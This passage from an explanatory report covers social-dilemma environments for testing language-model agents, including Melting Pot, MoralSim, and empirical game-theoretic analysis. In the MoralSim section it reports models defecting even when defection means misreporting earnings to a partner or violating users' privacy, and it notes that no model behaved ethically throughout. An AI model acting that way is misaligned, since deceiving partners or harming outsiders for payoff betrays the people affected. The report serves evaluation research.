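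To model the lake, a follower of Axelrod would start with five fishers and a growth rate, and add debts or gossip only if the model failed without them. Cross and colleagues built their agents in roughly this way. A follower of Edmonds and Moss would start with interviews with boat owners and then test which details she could drop.

Language models make it harder to defend either Axelrod's case for simple models or Edmonds and Moss's case for detailed ones. A two-line prompt looks simple, but nobody understands everything that went into the model's answer, so it lacks the main benefit Axelrod wanted from simplicity. Adding detail has also become easy, since a model can write a biography for every villager in seconds, but Edmonds and Moss wanted detail that came from evidence, and these biographies are invented.

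The ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues (2005) proposed deciding how much detail a model needs by testing whether it reproduces several observed patterns at once. For a fishery, these might be the total catch, the gap between large and small boats, and the response to a new quota. A model that is too simple will fail to reproduce at least one of them. If a detail affects none of them, the data give no reason to keep it.

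### What realism costs

Suppose a researcher wants to know how ten features of her simulated lake affect cooperation: group chat, public catch records, fines, uncertain regrowth, personas, debts, an elected leader, a fish market, long memory and a mix of models. If each feature can be on or off, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and running each one ten times takes 10,240 runs.

If each run is a ten-round game between two agents, the experiment requires about 205,000 decisions, which is large but feasible. If each run lasts 15 days, as in Emergence World, it requires 153,600 days of simulation. Even with a hundred towns running in parallel, that would take more than four years, and the companies providing the models would probably withdraw them before the end.

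She could switch on one feature at a time, which takes only 11 versions and 110 runs, but she would miss any effect that depends on two features together. For example, fines might help only if catches are public. Ten features form 45 such pairs. Statisticians have long used a compromise called a fractional factorial design. Here, a well-chosen set of 128 combinations can separate the ten single effects and all 45 pair effects, provided that combinations of three or more features don't matter much. With ten runs of each combination, she needs 1,280 runs, and each feature's average effect is estimated from 640 runs with it and 640 without.

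A hundred parallel towns could finish these in a little over six months. But the saving depends on an assumption that supporters of rich environments have most reason to doubt, because they expect behaviour to depend on many features at once.

### Steps between the extremes

Researchers don't have to jump from a payoff table to a town. The environments between them can be put in a rough order.

| Environment | What it adds | What becomes harder to establish |
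|---|---|---|
| Repeated matrix game | A shared past and an expected future | Little, because theory still gives the equilibria |
| Sequential dilemma on a grid | Moves that take time and skill, and a partial view | The payoffs, which the researcher has to estimate from play |
| Melting Pot | Partners the agents have never met | How far a score depends on the partners chosen |
| Text scenario, such as those in Concordia | Open-ended talk and action | Whether the agent or the narrator caused the outcome |
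| Town | Many activities at once, over days or weeks | The cause of almost anything |

The order is only rough because the steps add different things. Grid games have movement but usually no language, while text scenarios have language but often no physical skill. GovSim, which has a group chat and a single number to submit, falls between the first two rows.

Adding to an environment can also remove its dilemma. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which rewrote several grid games to run faster, checked for this with Schelling diagrams, which plot what a cooperator and a defector each earn against the number of other players who cooperate. In the public-goods game described at the start of this report, a player who contributes everything earns 8(k + 1) tokens if k others do the same, and a player who keeps everything earns 20 + 8k. Keeping everything always earns 12 tokens more, although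 everyone is better off if all contribute than if none do. Grid games have no such formula, so researchers run the game with each mix of known cooperators and defectors and measure their earnings. The same check would work in a town, and would show whether Emergence World's agents ever faced a dilemma over credits.

#### Melting Pot

Melting Pot is named for the mixing of unfamiliar agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) begins with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company has to test its cars both as a small minority on the road and as most of the traffic, because it does not know which they will be.

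The test separates the physical world, called the substrate, from the other agents in it, called the background population. Developers can train their agents on the substrate without limit, but the agents don't meet the background population until evaluation. The suite has 21 substrates and about 85 test scenarios. The Concordia contest later used the suite's resident and visitor modes. A third mode fills the world with copies of one agent to find out what would happen if everyone behaved like it, which would be useful to a company that runs many copies of one agent. In one substrate about chemical reactions, agents that did well with their training partners scored poorly among copies of themselves, because each had learned one specialised job.

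Several substrates turn a matrix game into a physical task. Players walk around collecting tokens for "cooperate" or "defect", and when two of them meet, the contents of their inventories determine the payoff. An agent with three cooperate tokens and one defect token plays as if it cooperated 75% of the time. Suppose it meets an agent with one of each, and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. It earns

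0.75 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0) + 0.25 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.875

Cooperation is now a matter of degree, and an observant player can guess from a rival's route what it is about to do.

Leibo and colleagues trained two versions of agents with each of three learning methods. One version learned from its own reward, and the prosocial version learned from the group's average reward. In some coordination games the two versions scored about equally well in training, but the prosocial agents did much worse in the test. They had only learned to cooperate with cooperators, and defectors exploited them. Prosocial agents also did worse on average across the whole suite. The exception was a game in which players must clean a river so that berries can grow, where only prosocial agents learned to do clearly better than random play.

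Prosocial agents could score low and still benefit the background agents, which generally earned more when prosocial agents were present. Melting Pot's main score covers only the tested agents, so any reward they give up to help the background agents lowers it. It is also uncertain how repeatable the comparisons between methods are, because the researchers trained each version only once per substrate.

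Melting Pot has no language, and an agent trained on one substrate cannot play another, but its separation of world and partners carries over easily to language models. For example, a researcher could keep a simulated server pool fixed and change only which companies' agents use it.

### The same dilemmas in a moral context

Most steps in the table change many things at once. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) keeps each game the same and changes the story around it. Its environment, MoralSim, is based on GovSim's code and uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game, each for two players. One version of the story is neutral. In the other three, defecting means doing something unethical: misreporting earnings to a business partner despite a contract, training an AI model on data that violates users' privacy, or making a household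 cleaner in a way that harms the environment.

The opponent either always cooperated or always defected, and in half the conditions the game ended early if the agent earned too little. Two games, four stories, two opponents and two survival rules make 32 conditions, and the researchers ran each five times. The table shows how often nine models cooperated, counting a partial contribution as partial cooperation.

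| Model | Neutral story | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

Every model cooperated more when defection was morally wrong as well as profitable, but the increase ranged from 8 points for Qwen to 48 for GPT-4o. A researcher who tested GPT-4o only with the neutral story would have badly underestimated its restraint. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and none behaved ethically throughout.

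The form of the game mattered as well as the story, with all nine models cooperating less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public-goods game. Backmann and colleagues suggest two reasons. A public-goods game allows partial contributions, which raised GPT-4o's score considerably, and the prompt for a prisoner's dilemma has to state the gains from defecting, which may make defection look legitimate. Rewording the prompts changed the scores by less than two points on average, although the researchers tested this with only two models and two conditions.

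Most models behaved more ethically in the contract story than in the privacy and environmental ones. The contract story is about keeping a promise rather than avoiding harm to outsiders, but its players are also partners, while those in the other two stories are competitors. Backmann and colleagues' design therefore cannot separate the effect of the relationship from that of the kind of harm. They cite an earlier study by Lorè and Heydari as finding that the relationship between players strongly affects cooperation. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the same study as separating a model's grasp of a game's structure from its response to framing, such as diplomacy or a dealing between casual friends.

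The privacy story also alters the dilemma. If both companies respect privacy, they share the market equally, and if only one does, the other gets 75% of it. One-sided cheating therefore moves users from one company to the other without reducing the companies' combined total, whereas in the usual table it lowers the pair's total from 6 to 5. The story's harm falls on the users, who are not players.

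*A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* (2026) separates such influences better. The agent manages Hospital A and decides whether to transfer a batch of emergency supplies to Hospital B or keep it. The payoffs are always 5, 3, 1 and 0. In one world a regional arrangement covers both hospitals' supplies, and in the other each hospital has its own. The researchers predicted more transfers under the shared arrangement. They also varied the background text in five ways, including neutral padding that adds length but no relevant facts, and the layout in four. Combining every world, background and layout gives 40 prompts. An agent that responds sensibly should react to the arrangement and ignore the padding and the layout.

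### Whether the ranking of models persists

A company choosing an agent may not need to know exactly how often each model cooperates. It may be enough that the model that cooperates most in a simple game also cooperates most once deployed.

The MoralSim results are somewhat encouraging, with a rank correlation of about 0.91 between the two columns of the table (1 would mean an identical order). But most of that agreement comes from the four least cooperative models, which kept their places. Among the other five the correlation is only about 0.5, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from first place to third. Both columns also come from the same games, code and scripted opponents, so the comparison tests a change of story, not a richer environment.

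No published study appears to have run one dilemma at several levels of complexity with the same models and compared the rankings. Kumar and colleagues come closest, because after the six games they had the same models work as research teams. Four teams of two or three specialised agents worked in sequence on one shared budget, analysed an invented dataset whose correct answers the researchers knew, and wrote a report. The datasets concerned ecology, faulty sensors, medical markers and mapping.

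Models that put more effort into the coordination game wrote more accurate reports, and behaviour in a joint-production game also predicted results. These associations remained after the researchers controlled for other factors, so they conclude that cooperativeness is more than general ability. The games were a median of 67 times faster than the research task and used 38 times fewer tokens, which makes them attractive for screening.

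For social dilemmas, the evidence is weaker than that summary suggests. In the coordination game, each player earns twice the lowest effort in the group minus their own effort. If everyone else chooses 10, a player earns 10 by also choosing 10 and 9 by choosing 9, so nobody gains by slacking alone. The research teams likewise shared a goal. The study therefore shows that one kind of teamwork predicts another. It gives a company less evidence about whether an agent will show restraint when doing so leaves its owner worse off. All the models were open-weight, with at most 70 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to the largest models of autumn 2026.

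A ranking also depends on who the partners are. *CoopEval* (2026), in which different models play one another, notes that performance in general-sum games can only be measured relative to some population. A model that forgives defections may rank first among cooperators and last among exploiters. If the partners change between a matrix game and a simulated town, the ranking may change even though every model plays as before.

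A proper test would present one dilemma, such as a quota on shared servers, as a payoff table, as a repeated game with messages, as a task with real tools in a sandbox, and as part of a two-week town, with the same partners each time. With only eight models, the model rankings from any two versions would need a correlation of about 0.74 to make chance an unlikely explanation, so the test would need more models or a very strong result. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to simpler tasks. It estimates a model's preferences separately from individual choices, such as how to divide money, and from strategic games, using the same units so that the two estimates can be compared.

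### From a rich environment back to a payoff table

Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, deriving a small game from a rich simulation. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey more than twenty years of work with this method. The researcher chooses a few strategies, runs them against one another in the simulator and averages the results into a payoff table. She then analyses the table as a game, uses what she learns to choose further strategies, and repeats the process. Leibo and colleagues used a version of this method to produce their tables for Gathering and Wolfpack. Others have used it to study why a 2003 contest between automated traders tended to descend into ruinous price cutting.

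In a hypothetical example, two companies share a server pool, and each can give its agent one of two instructions. The "Keep" instruction is to stay within the agreed quota and stop lending capacity to anyone who exceeds it. The "Grab" instruction is to take spare capacity whenever possible. A researcher runs each pairing of instructions 30 times in a detailed sandbox with email, logs and deadlines, and counts the jobs each company completes in three simulated weeks.

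| | Other company: Keep | Other company: Grab |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | 60, 60 | 30, 50 |
| **Grab** | 50, 30 | 40, 40 |

Against Keep, a company does better with Keep (60 against 50). Against Grab, it does better with Grab (40 against 30). The game is therefore a stag hunt and not a prisoner's dilemma, and both companies choosing Keep is a Nash equilibrium, as is both choosing Grab. If p is the chance that the other company chooses Keep, Keep is the better choice when

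60p + 30(1 − p) > 50p + 40(1 − p)

which means when p is above one half. The companies' problem is mainly one of trust, so an announcement or a public log might be enough, whereas a prisoner's dilemma would call for penalties.

In this analysis the players are the companies, which choose instructions, and the agents only carry them out. This suits language models because the analysis doesn't have to assume that the agents are rational. If an agent with the Keep instruction often misreads the log and exceeds its quota by accident, the 60 already includes the effect of those mistakes.

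The table may be wrong, however. Suppose each average has a standard error of 6. Against a partner that keeps, Keep has an advantage of 10 over Grab, but the standard error of that advantage is about 8.5, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −7 to 27. If the true value is negative, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With four times as many runs, the interval would narrow to about 2 to 18.

Results also depend on which strategies the researcher thought to include. Suppose a third instruction, to keep the quota for two weeks and take everything in the last, earns 66 against Keep. A company could then gain 6 by abandoning the peaceful equilibrium. Game theorists call this possible gain regret, and it was zero in the smaller table. The number of simulations grows quickly as strategies are added, because the researcher has to simulate every mix of them. Ten interchangeable companies can form 11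 mixes with two instructions and 1,001 with five, which would take 10,010 runs at ten runs per mix.

Wellman and colleagues emphasise that the simulator is itself a model, so the table is a model of a model. The table also reduces three weeks of events to one choice at the start. It leaves out who broke the quota first, what the agents wrote to each other, and whether a warning in the second week could have stopped the conflict. It also omits how difficult each strategy is to carry out, which is what separated Gathering from Wolfpack. Finally, averages hide the spread of outcomes. A company that completes 50 jobs on average may complete 50 every time, or 100 in half of the runs and none in the other half, and it would want to know which before connecting its agent to the pool.
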